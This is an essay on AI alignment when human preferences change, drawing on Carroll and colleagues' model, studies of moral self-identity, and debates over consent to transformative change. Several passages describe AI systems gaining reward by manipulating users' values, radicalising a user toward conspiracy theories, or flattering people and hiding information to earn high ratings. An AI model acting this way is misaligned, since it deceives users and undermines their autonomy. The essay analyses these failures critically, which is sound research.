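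Computer scientists usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. The AI looks for a policy, or general way of acting, that earns the highest total reward. Carroll and colleagues' main change is to replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. The AI's actions can now change both the world and the person's cognitive state, so she may score the same event high at one time and low at another.

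Sometimes one policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. Otherwise, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions the AI should serve. Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state he scores exposure at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further exposure at 100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, three exposures come to

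−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and every later one adds another 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't favour Bob's natural state, although most people would say that state is the one that counts. The same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, so the right answer can depend on facts about the change that the reward functions leave out. The same problem arises with the nurse's sceptical and strict selves, since identical numbers could describe losing her faith and deepening it.

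### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a whole course of events, most of which correspond roughly to existing methods or proposals.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her last one, applied to everything | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
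| Initial reward | Her first one, applied to everything | It can lock in her early values or leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | It can't improve on her natural development and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her own at each moment, as long as the AI leaves the development of her values unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
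| Myopic reward | Her current one, one step at a time | It misses long-term harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single standard chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Inaction may be the only permitted policy |

Under the initial-reward objective, the nurse stays on the ward because she now rates staying at 10 and moving at 2. Under the final-reward objective, she moves to the office because she would come to rate that life at 14 and would never rate the ward above 10. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to a common method of training chatbots, in which people rate responses after reading them. A system can get high ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them.

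An AI that serves only a person's initial values can still have reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues show this with the case of Derek, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will change his preferences by encouraging him to write, because the ambition requires it. It will keep encouraging him even after he has come to give his life a score of −10 at every step, because it disregards his new preferences.

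Simply limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't help either. An AI that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may show people clickbait, which gets their attention at once and makes them trust its recommendations less later. An AI that planned further ahead could take that loss of trust into account, but it would also have more time to benefit from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. They prove that if her average real-time reward after the change can be higher than any policy could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

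Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a privileged reward because it judges everything by one standard, the person's extrapolated wishes. They see nothing wrong with this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but say that choosing one for complex settings is hard. Derek's case shows a further risk. The wishes of the nurse's idealized self might be easiest to satisfy if the actual nurse became someone who shared neither her present values nor the idealized ones. For example, an idealized self devoted to the hospital's patients might want the actual nurse to become a tireless administrator who never thinks about anything else. Carroll and colleagues also restrict their analysis to cognitive states that a person could reach, and acknowledge that these may not include the states people aspire to. The analysis would presumably exclude the state a person would be in after three centuries of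 study.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is their own. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as leaving the person alone under every reward function she could come to have. ParetoUD selects one of these policies such that no other is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the rest. It would let the AI get the ward a better hoist, which the nurse would welcome with or without her faith. It would forbid the transfer, because moving scores 2 and staying scores 10 by her present values. With Bob, it forbids everything except leaving him alone.

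Pettigrew's weighted sum isn't one of the eight, although the model could include it, and it would create a similar incentive. With equal weights, the transfer is worth 8 and loses to the ward. But if the AI could produce an office self so enthusiastic that it scored its life at 30, the transfer would be worth 16. A rule that seems fair when a person uses it to choose between known futures can be dangerous when used by an AI that can decide which self does the scoring.

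The examples are deliberately small. They show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, which no real system does. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with full knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of what is best for them.

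### Unstable judgements about kidneys

These models assume that a person has definite values at any given time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable moral judgements are over a couple of weeks. They asked participants to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes, and time on the waiting list.

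Participants could take part in up to five sessions, each with 60 of these choices. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and the facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated choices between 6 and 20 percent of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were more evenly divided.

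The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to see which facts the person seemed to rely on. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). Some people changed much more than others. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, how often their answers changed and how much their fitted models changed. 153 people were in the less stable half on both measures, and 147 were in the more stable half on both. AI models trained on an individual's own answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group than for the more stable group. For the less stable group, errors also increased with time since training in three of the four tests.

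Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, weighed more facts, or took longer. But people are also likely to be almost undecided under these conditions, so a small lapse of attention could change their answer. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they thought mattered. An AI should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that come from working out what matters, but it can't tell which is which from a record of someone's choices. The researchers conclude that it would help to ask people for their reasons.

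The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, so the figures may not apply to doctors, or to commitments as deep as the nurse's faith. Still, the study makes it harder to rely on present values as a fixed standard. If the nurse gives the office life a 2 today, she might give it a 4 next week. A 4 is still well below 10, but if she rated moving and staying at 9 and 10, the answer might depend on the day the AI asked her.

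### Governing how preferences change

If any choice of preferences is open to objection, one alternative is to put limits on how an AI may change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this approach. They think Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, and they argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a person's identity to abstract values, and propose five constraints on an AI that affects them:

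- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

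The constraints are more selective than a ban on influence. If the AI isn't sure what the nurse wants, the last constraint favours a six-month secondment to the office over a permanent transfer. The limit on speed would stop the AI from talking her out of her faith in a weekend, even if she thanked the AI afterwards. The test of looking back protects her less, because it uses her preferences at the end of the period, when she would score the office at 14. The constraint on beliefs covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. Whether God exists is presumably a matter of fact, but Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, so the constraint would give the AI little guidance about her faith.

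Kanwal and Tran leave open how much change is too much and which baseline to use, and much depends on both. For the nurse, the baseline could be five years on the ward without any AI or five years with a persuasive human manager. They also concede that not intervening is an inadequate baseline where a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Once a model includes changing preferences, they write, we need further moral commitments to determine which changes are improvements.

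An AI can also do harm by holding people's values in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in an abstract space, and a second point, which moves over time, represents the values that work best in current social conditions. As people learn from experience, they move towards this second point, but each assistant draws its user back towards its model of their values, which is based partly on what they used to value.

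For one person and a steadily moving target, Tomašev and colleagues work out how far behind the person ends up:

lag = speed of the target × (*a* + *m*) / (*m* × *e*),

where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *m* is how quickly it updates its model of the user, and *e* is how quickly the user learns from experience. In their standard settings, *a* and *m* are both 0.1 and *e* is 0.05. The lag is then 40 times the speed of the target, compared with 20 times if the assistant has no pull at all. If the assistant updates five times as quickly, so that *m* is 0.5, the lag falls to 24 times. In this model, any fixed amount of pull makes people worse at adapting.

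Users may not notice this, because they judge the assistant by how well it agrees with them. In the simulations, people with strongly attached assistants kept using them after a sudden change in social conditions, even though both the people and their assistants were badly out of date. Tomašev and colleagues connect this result with Pettigrew's work, because an assistant that learns only from a person's past preferences gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. Citing Paul, they add that such an assistant might prevent the transformative experiences through which people grow.

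They propose that an assistant should weaken its pull when its user has fallen behind, while also updating its model of her faster. In their simulations, an assistant that only weakened its pull kept an outdated model of the user and drew her back after she had adapted. But to apply the proposal, an assistant would need to know where its user's values should be heading. In the simulations, they assume that values are better the more closely they fit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as an ethical claim, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. If hospitals came to judge nurses by how quickly they freed up beds, the nurse's patience with the dying would count under this assumption as a failure to adapt, and her assistant would stop helping her hold on to it.

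## Whether the idealized self is the same person

When the nurse weighs her present values against those she would have after five years in an office, she assumes that both lives would be hers. Some philosophers doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry attributes to Paul and Ullmann-Margalit what it calls the replacement model, on which a person who changes deeply enough ceases to exist and somebody new takes her place. If three centuries of study would change the nurse that deeply, operators who consult her idealized self are consulting another person, however accurate their model.

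### Three senses of "the same person"

*The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) distinguishes similarity from numerical identity, the relation of being one and the same individual. It uses the example of identical twins, who may be impossible to tell apart but need two passports. A person can also become very unlike her earlier self and still be the same individual. If the nurse lost her faith, she would keep her passport and her debts. People's moral outlook sometimes changes dramatically after a trauma, but according to *Moral Enhancement*, an article on whether people may deliberately improve their own motives, we don't think that someone else has literally replaced them.

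Psychological connection comes in degrees. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, counts a direct connection whenever a later person remembers an earlier one's experience, carries out an intention she formed, or still has one of her beliefs or desires. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, explains that Parfit distinguishes connectedness, which depends on how many of these links hold directly between two times, from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, quotes a definition on which connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number in the lives of nearly all actual people.

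An idealized self can be continuous with the original person but hardly connected to her. Suppose the nurse's idealized self loses, each year, 2 percent of the links it still has with her as she is today. It keeps about 55 percent of them after 30 years (0.98³⁰) and about 0.2 percent after 300 years (0.98³⁰⁰). It is still continuous with her because it loses almost nothing from one day to the next.

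Practical identity consists of the values and projects that guide a person's actions. In *Transformed By Faith*, Chan (2019) holds that someone can remain the same person metaphysically while acquiring a new practical identity. A person can also keep either her memories or her practical identity after losing the other. A nurse with severe amnesia might still pray before each shift and sit with the dying. Another nurse might stop praying after losing her faith, even though she remembers every prayer.

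The charge that idealization replaces a person with someone else is strongest when it concerns practical identity rather than numerical identity. The nurse's sceptical and strict selves are both models of how her own life might go, so neither has to be a model of somebody else. But the AI intends to act on what her idealized self wants, and if those wants come from projects she has never had, that self's memories of her childhood do little to answer the charge.

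### The nobleman's instruction to his wife

Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will want to keep it when he is older, so he signs a contract to give it away. He tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". She must promise not to do what his corrupted later self asks.

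The young man's plan would make no sense if he expected to die in the ordinary way, because a stranger would not inherit the estates or be bound by the contract. Many direct psychological connections would survive too, since the older man would presumably remember signing the contract and might love his wife as much as ever. The older man would have lost only the ideals, but the young man has built his life around them, so the young man's claim is about practical identity.

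Nulty helps explain how one loss can matter so much. He argues that counting psychological links, as Parfit does, misses the special role that interests play in making someone a particular kind of person. A professor's wish to finish a book ties together years of work and many smaller wishes, whereas a child's wish to ride in a plane isn't tied to anything else. The nobleman's socialism and the nurse's faith are like the professor's wish, because they tie together much of what each person wants and does.

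The older man might reply that he has grown up. He may have seen other estates fail after their owners gave them away, or he may have come to enjoy being rich. His wife can't tell which from the loss of his ideals alone. Similarly, the nurse could tell the operators to treat the loss of her faith as her death and to ignore any sceptic who claims to speak for her. Her instruction would be good evidence of what her practical identity includes, but it wouldn't show that the sceptic was mistaken about God.

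Christine Korsgaard argues against Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysics. Careers and friendships take years, and nobody can pursue them without identifying with the person who will carry them on. Anomaly replies that this establishes unity only for as long as the projects last. A rewarding project may take a few weeks, and even a lifelong friendship can survive great changes in the friends. Korsgaard's argument may well give the nurse reason to identify with herself at retirement, which she has plans for, but it gives her much less reason to identify with a self three centuries from now, because none of her plans extend that far.

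### A believer's reward and a believer's viewpoint

Pascal's wager offers an unbeliever a self-interested reason to seek faith. If there is any chance that belief leads to infinite happiness, its expected value is greater than that of any finite good. Chan's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarizes it, can be set out in three premises:

1. Only someone whom faith has transformed would enjoy the reward.
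2. That transformation would give the unbeliever a different practical identity.
3. An outcome is in a person's self-interest only if it benefits someone with her practical identity.

It follows that the reward is no benefit to the unbeliever, so the wager gives her no self-interested reason to believe.

The third premise is the hardest to accept. A man who has been too depressed since childhood to care about anything has an interest in recovering, even though it would give him values and projects he has never had. If the nurse learned that she would be in severe pain a year after losing her faith, she would probably dread it as her own. The premise is more plausible for goods that benefit a person only if she cares about them. For example, an unbeliever may see no attraction in an eternity of worship.

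Under CEV, nobody lives the idealized self's life, so the nurse isn't offered that self's happiness. Chan's argument instead affects how the operators can justify following its wishes. If the idealized self doesn't share her practical identity, they can't merely say that they are giving *her* what she wants. They have to show that its wishes are good for her.

Paul thinks a changed self is alien because we can't now imagine life from its point of view. In work from 2017, she distinguishes two ways of imagining one's future. A childless woman can imagine herself, as she is now, with a baby in the house. Imagining that life from the perspective of the mother she would become, with the mother's preferences, is much harder, and Paul holds that she can't do it because that self is too unlike her. The philosopher David Velleman similarly distinguishes picturing what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz from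 imagining *being* Napoleon, which would leave no trace of the person doing the imagining.

This limit is real, but it doesn't show that the idealized self is a different person. The encyclopedia entry adds that people generally fail to empathize with their distant future selves, even when those selves haven't changed dramatically. Few adults can see the world as they did at six, and we don't conclude that a different person has replaced the child. Paul's claim does show that the nurse can't imagine her idealized self's outlook to check whether she would recognize that self as her own.

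### What people think would change them most

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked Americans which changes would make someone a different person. In one of their five online studies, 148 participants read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average rating was 2.3 if Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 if he could no longer recognize objects. It rose to 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and to 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

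In another study, 209 people rated how much someone would change, from 0 to 100 percent, after taking a pill that permanently removed a single trait. The average rating was 60.7 for moral traits, 51.8 for personality traits and 39.2 for memories. Religious piety, which independent raters classed as moral, scored 52.1, the lowest of the twelve moral traits but well above the average for memories. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years, they rated the change in him at 64.0 if he had become spiritual and 48.5 if his childhood memories had faded. Judging by these figures, most people would regard a change in the nurse's faith as a large change in who she is.

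Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that such studies measure similarity rather than identity. A participant who says Jim is no longer the same person may mean only that he has changed a lot, and would still think he owes his debts. Everett and colleagues tested this by asking about duties. They told 290 people that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, such as a parent or friend. When the operation had no psychological effect, 18 percent said neither patient was their loved one, compared with 32 percent when both patients had lost their memories and 40 percent when both had lost their consciences. Participants then learned that there was medicine for only one patient. More chose to save neither if the patients had lost their consciences, although most still saved the one with their loved one's brain.

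Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people were thinking about more than similarity. But a participant might refuse to save a patient without a conscience because he seems dangerous, not because he seems to be someone else. Starmans and Bloom's objection remains strong against using these ratings to show that a numerically different person has replaced the original. It is less damaging to claims about practical identity, which partly concerns how similar a person's values remain. Urminsky and Bartels propose treating such ratings as measures of "personal continuity", a graded judgement of how much of what defines a person persists.

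### Whether moral idealization is the most threatening kind

If moral traits are the core of a person, making someone morally better might seem the surest way to replace her. The pill results give this some support. A pill that removed psychopathy scored 73.6, the highest of any pill that changed a moral trait, although most people would call its effect an improvement. Strohminger and Nichols also cite earlier research in which people were especially reluctant to take drugs that would increase their empathy or kindness.

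But the direction of the change matters when people think about themselves. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics and to rate how much they would still be themselves after each change, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). One group imagined improvements, another imagined the characteristics getting worse, and a third imagined unspecified changes. The average rating across all characteristics was 27.0 for improvement and 50.4 for worsening. The gap was especially large for morality and personality.

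In a follow-up, 299 participants chose the characteristics they most expected to improve, stay the same or get worse, then rated all three outcomes for each characteristic.

| What participants imagined | They expected improvement | They expected no change | They expected worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 18.8 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| No change | 34.2 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| Worsening | 69.1 | 72.3 | 39.5 |

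The bottom row shows that a decline disrupts people's sense of themselves much less if they expected it. People also felt less like themselves if a characteristic stayed the same when they had expected it to improve. A third study, with 310 people, found the same pattern for desires. When participants wanted a characteristic to improve, improvement scored 14.7, no change 32.8 and worsening 67.8.

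*How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity* (Molouki, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains such results by suggesting that people's idea of who they are includes a theory of how they will develop. Most people expect to get better, so a wanted improvement fits their theory, while an unwanted change contradicts it and therefore seems larger. People also have theories about which of their features cause the others, and a change seems more disruptive when it affects a feature that much else depends on. The nurse's faith is probably such a feature, since it explains her choice of work as well as her prayers.

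Other findings suggest that a change can greatly affect identity even when the person wants it. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found that moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants judged how much Jim's identity changed when he became a good or a bad person and either endorsed the change or didn't. The average was 75.8 if he endorsed it and 79.7 if he didn't, a reliable but small difference. Morality may not be unique in this respect, since *The Aesthetic Self* reports that changes in taste in music and art can have similar effects when each participant considers only one change.

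Together, the studies suggest that the same moral idealization could be among the changes least or most threatening to identity, depending on how the person views it beforehand. Fred wants to outgrow his hatred, so he would see a Fred without it as a continuation of himself. *Moral Enhancement* adds that people have reason to preserve a deep characteristic only if it has some value, and Fred's hatred may have none. The nurse would probably see losing her faith as a change for the worse, even if her later self called it moral progress.

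The operators of CEV also can't tell people in advance what their idealized selves will value. This resembles the condition in which Molouki and Bartels told participants only that a characteristic would change. Participants reacted to that almost as badly as to a decline, with an average of 43.9 across all characteristics and 63.1 for unspecified moral changes. If the operators promise the nurse only that centuries of reflection will alter her morals, she may well react the same way, but her reaction wouldn't show whether the changes would be good.

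### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit would reject the usual form of the charge of replacement. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. If the machine left the original body intact, there would be two people with the same memories and intentions, and they couldn't both be numerically identical to the traveller. Yet the copy's mind would be the same whether or not the original was destroyed. As Anomaly summarizes Parfit's view, identity is psychological connectedness and continuity plus uniqueness, and uniqueness usually has no importance of its own. The nurse should therefore ask how closely her idealized self is related to her, instead of whether it is her.

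This answers the numerical version of the charge but makes the psychological version more serious. Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* quotes Parfit on a dying man whose copy has lived its own life for forty years. Parfit concedes that the man's relation to this copy is "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". The nurse's idealized self is in a similar position. It begins with everything she remembers and cares about on the day the AI models her, then adds three centuries of simulated study while she goes on nursing. Parfit also thinks that people may rationally care less about a future self as their psychological connections to it weaken, though they don't have to. His view doesn't oblige the nurse to give a self so weakly connected to her much influence over her life.

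Another reply is that a representative doesn't have to be the person represented. A lawyer who has never prayed can represent the nurse at a tribunal over her refusal to take part in certain procedures. If he can speak for her, an idealized self that has lost her faith might be able to as well.

The comparison with the lawyer offers limited support, because he speaks for the nurse only since she hired him, and he argues for what she wants even if he disagrees. The idealized self would act on its own view of what she should have, and she hasn't appointed it. Its authority to speak for her was supposed to come from being her, with better information. Defenders who stop relying on that can still treat its opinion as expert evidence, or look for some act of hers that gives it authority. These approaches don't require it to be the same person as her, but they need more justification than the fact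 that the AI began with her.

### What a person may do to her later selves

Treating later selves as other people also restricts what the present self may do. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who have no vote and so need special protection. He concluded that if it would be wrong to treat somebody else in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat one's own future self like that. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson 2023) applies this conclusion to patients who refuse treatment.

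In one of Wilkinson's cases, John spent part of his twenties making decisions by rolling dice. Some of those rolls led him to register an instruction that doctors should not resuscitate him if his heart stopped. He is now 50 and healthy, and hasn't thought about the instruction for years when he collapses at a party. If John's husband rolled a die and told the guests not to call an ambulance, somebody should overrule him. Wilkinson suggests that the young John is now so distant from the man who collapses that his instruction should not be decisive either.

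Wilkinson's identity-relative paternalism holds that we should stop people from doing to weakly connected future selves what we could justifiably stop them from doing to others. We would not force a man to give part of his liver to save his brother, so the principle doesn't allow doctors to perform a caesarean on a woman who refuses one, even if motherhood or bereavement will greatly change her. It also lets James make the mistake of refusing a vaccine, though he may fall ill within months, because the James who would suffer is so closely connected to the one who decides. Wilkinson argues that the moral case against harming someone stays constant over time, while a person's self-interested reasons, on which we normally defer to her, weaken with psychological distance.

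He proposes that an old, unreviewed advance directive might stop being binding and instead count like a relative's opinion. The nurse's form could similarly stop being binding if she signed it at 30 and had very different values at 60. The principle also works against the nobleman, because the more he insists that the older man is somebody else, the less right he has to give away that man's land.

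Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, argues that Wilkinson faces a dilemma. If the later self is a different person from the earlier one, interference protects a third party and isn't paternalism. If they are the same person, the interference can't be justified by their being distinct. Saunders allows that Wilkinson may escape by holding, with Parfit, that the relation between the selves comes in degrees. It then matters less whether the interference counts as paternalism than how much protection each degree justifies.

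Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, argues that the principle contradicts itself, using the example of an oboist with a fatal illness that is destroying her hearing and dexterity. A drug would slow these losses but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may come to regret the lost time with her family. If she refuses it, she may find life without music joyless. Either regretful self would have priorities opposite to her current ones, and so would be only weakly connected to her. Schantz concludes that the principle implies we should stop her both from taking the drug and from refusing it.

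He considers the reply that we could compare how likely and how severe the two harms are, and answers that this would require near-omniscience about how her values will change. He also denies that he has confused the case of a person who puts music first with that of a person who puts family first, since people facing such choices are often unsure which they value more.

The charge of contradiction seems too strong. If the oboist were unconscious and her sister had to decide, we wouldn't stop the sister from choosing either option after careful thought. By Wilkinson's test, then, we shouldn't stop the oboist. His principle applies most clearly to reckless choices like John's, which we wouldn't let anyone make for somebody else. Schantz's point about prediction is stronger, but it depends on our not knowing how people's values will change. An AI that could reliably forecast those changes might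 find many choices in which a distant later self would suffer, and Wilkinson's principle could then allow it to interfere far more often than any doctor does.

Even such an AI couldn't use the principle to justify moving the nurse off the ward. If she stays, her later selves will share her present values, so the principle requires deferring to her judgement about what is good for them. The self who would have loved organising rotas will never exist, and Wilkinson accepts that preventing a later self from existing doesn't harm it. The same is true of the self that has studied for three centuries, which exists only as a model.

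## Consent to a change one cannot foresee

Even if the idealized self doesn't speak for the nurse merely by being her, the operators can still ask for her permission. She is competent, she can read their form, and people often agree to things they know little about. But the form concerns a self she can't imagine, and some philosophers and doctors argue that nobody can give informed consent to such a change. Surgeons and psychiatrists already face this problem.

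### What makes consent valid

Consent allows someone to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, a person consents to another person's action under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer hasn't consented to the doctor touching them for any other reason. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, gives the example of a surgeon who finds an infected appendix during another operation. The patient's consent to that operation doesn't cover removing the appendix.

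Valid consent requires competence, adequate information and voluntariness. To be competent under the UK guidelines quoted in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023), a patient must be able to understand, retain and use the relevant information and communicate a decision. Doctors assess competence one decision at a time, so someone with dementia may be competent to decide about immediate pain relief but not about long-term medication. Information is adequate if the patient understands whatever is material to her choice, such as a risk of infertility but not the width of a needle. Consent is voluntary if nobody coerces her. She can also normally withdraw consent after giving it.

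Outside medicine, people can consent with much less information. Jacobs points out that someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has still agreed to pay for it. Medical consent requires more information because patients give up important rights to people who know far more than they do.

### From imagining to consenting

Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, examine what they call the transformation argument, which they reject. If we add Jacobs's point about material information, it has three premises:

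1. A patient's consent is valid only if she understands what is material to her decision.
2. What a transformative treatment will be like, and what she will care about afterwards, are material.
3. She can't understand these things until she has had the treatment.

It follows that she can't validly consent to a transformative treatment beforehand.

The third premise resembles Paul's claim that people can't imagine transformative outcomes, but it is about understanding, not imagining. A woman can understand that a treatment will make her infertile without being able to imagine how she will feel about it in ten years. If this kind of understanding is enough for consent, the third premise is false. If understanding has to include imagining, the first premise is far stricter than the rule doctors follow.

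Paul's argument is about choosing rationally, which is also different from giving permission. People can validly consent to things they have no good reason to choose. A gambler who stakes his savings on one spin of a roulette wheel has agreed to lose them if the bet fails, however foolish the bet. Getting from "she can't imagine the outcome" to "she can't consent to it" requires a further claim about what doctors owe their patients.

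### Five surgical patients

Egerton, a philosopher, and Capitelli-McMahon, who works in plastic surgery, describe five patients based on real cases. A 22-year-old has surgery on a crooked nose despite being warned that such operations disappoint people more often than many other cosmetic procedures do. The operation succeeds, but six months later the patient regrets it because it "wasn't what I expected it to be like". A 38-year-old who has had breast cancer chooses to have a breast rebuilt from abdominal tissue. Afterwards the patient feels more comfortable with their appearance but doesn't feel that the body is theirs.

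Another patient, aged 50, loses a middle finger to a circular saw. Surgeons could try to reattach it, which would mean months of physiotherapy, or close the wound. The patient can't be bothered with the physiotherapy, chooses the simpler operation and is still happy with the decision three months later. A 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth agrees to surgery after a detailed explanation of how it will affect eating and speech. Six months later, the patient feels resentful and very low, but doesn't dispute having had the information.

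The last patient, aged 57, has burns over 65 percent of their body and an estimated 84 percent risk of death. The patient consents to some early procedures, then begins to refuse even dressing changes. Nobody on the team, which includes psychiatrists, judges the patient suicidal. The patient later regrets refusing, but dies of infections.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that such cases put doctors in a dilemma. If the doctor treats the experience as transformative, the patient can't weigh the options, and the doctor has no basis for deciding what to tell them. If the doctor treats it as normal, some amount of information should be enough, but no amount can let the patient know what the experience will be like or how they may change. They think doctors in practice treat these decisions as normal and may wrongly believe they have given patients the support they need.

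The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because a transformative outcome can be partly unknowable and still have many features a patient can weigh. Information about physiotherapy settled the choice for the patient with the missing finger, and the patient with breast cancer could consider the fact that earlier radiotherapy made poor healing more likely.

The outcomes are also weak evidence of whether the patients consented. The patient with the missing finger knew no more about living without it than the patient with mouth cancer knew about life after surgery, and being pleased later doesn't make the earlier consent more valid. The mouth cancer case best supports Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, because even a thorough explanation didn't prepare the patient for what followed. But the alternative was a painful death, so surgeons would not have helped the patient by refusing to operate on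 the grounds that nobody could consent to such a change.

### Permission and fit

Psychedelic-assisted therapy combines psychotherapy with a drug such as psilocybin or LSD. *The trip is not the transformation* (Caporuscio, 2026) describes a trial participant who had been drinking since he was seventeen and found alcohol "irrelevant" after a single session. He presumably wanted that change. Jacobs is more concerned about changes that patients didn't come for. In one trial, participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit an average of seven times. Those who finally succeeded often said that quitting was one of the least important effects of the treatment.

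Not everyone experiences such changes, and they aren't always welcome. In a pooled analysis that Jacobs cites, 18 percent of participants in psilocybin studies said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25 and 7 percent.

Jacobs holds that informed consent is meant to stop doctors from treating people without permission and to help patients choose treatments that fit their values. A Jehovah's Witness who agrees to a treatment without knowing it involves a blood transfusion has missed the chance to make such a choice. Jacobs thinks that patients can give permission for psychedelic therapy if they are well prepared. Smith and Sisti, for example, propose telling them they may become more spiritual or feel they have lost themselves, and Smith and Appelbaum suggest letting them talk to former patients. But Jacobs argues that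 no preparation can help them judge whether the treatment fits their values, because they don't know what it will be like or what they will value afterwards. They can still make an autonomous leap of faith, but he thinks doctors shouldn't call it informed consent.

His claim about fit seems too pessimistic, partly because of a point he makes himself. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong can still give informed consent to one, so a patient only has to know how a treatment bears on her values, even if it conflicts with them. If a doctor told the nurse that a treatment might end her faith, she would know something very important about how it bore on her values, even if she couldn't imagine life without God.

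Jacobs argues that if informed consent is impossible, doctors can't be required to obtain it, as long as they don't deceive or pressure anyone. He therefore doesn't conclude that they should stop offering the therapy. He notes that medicine already has other ways to justify treatment, such as the emergency exception and proxy decisions. But those are for patients who can't decide for themselves, and the nurse can. An AI company could also abuse Jacobs's principle by designing a system too strange for anyone to understand and then claiming that it had no duty to obtain informed consent.

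### How much a patient has to understand

Kious and colleagues object that transformation is a matter of degree. Nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it, and a novel or a conversation can begin to change someone's values. They see no principled way to say in advance which experiences are transformative. But mild and drastic changes can still differ even if the boundary between them is vague, so this objection isn't decisive.

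Their better objection is that the transformation argument would also invalidate consent to some medical treatments. Patients consent to life-saving amputations, antidepressants and brain implants for Parkinson's disease without fully appreciating what life will be like afterwards. If their consent is valid, then people can validly consent to a change without being able to foresee what life will be like after it.

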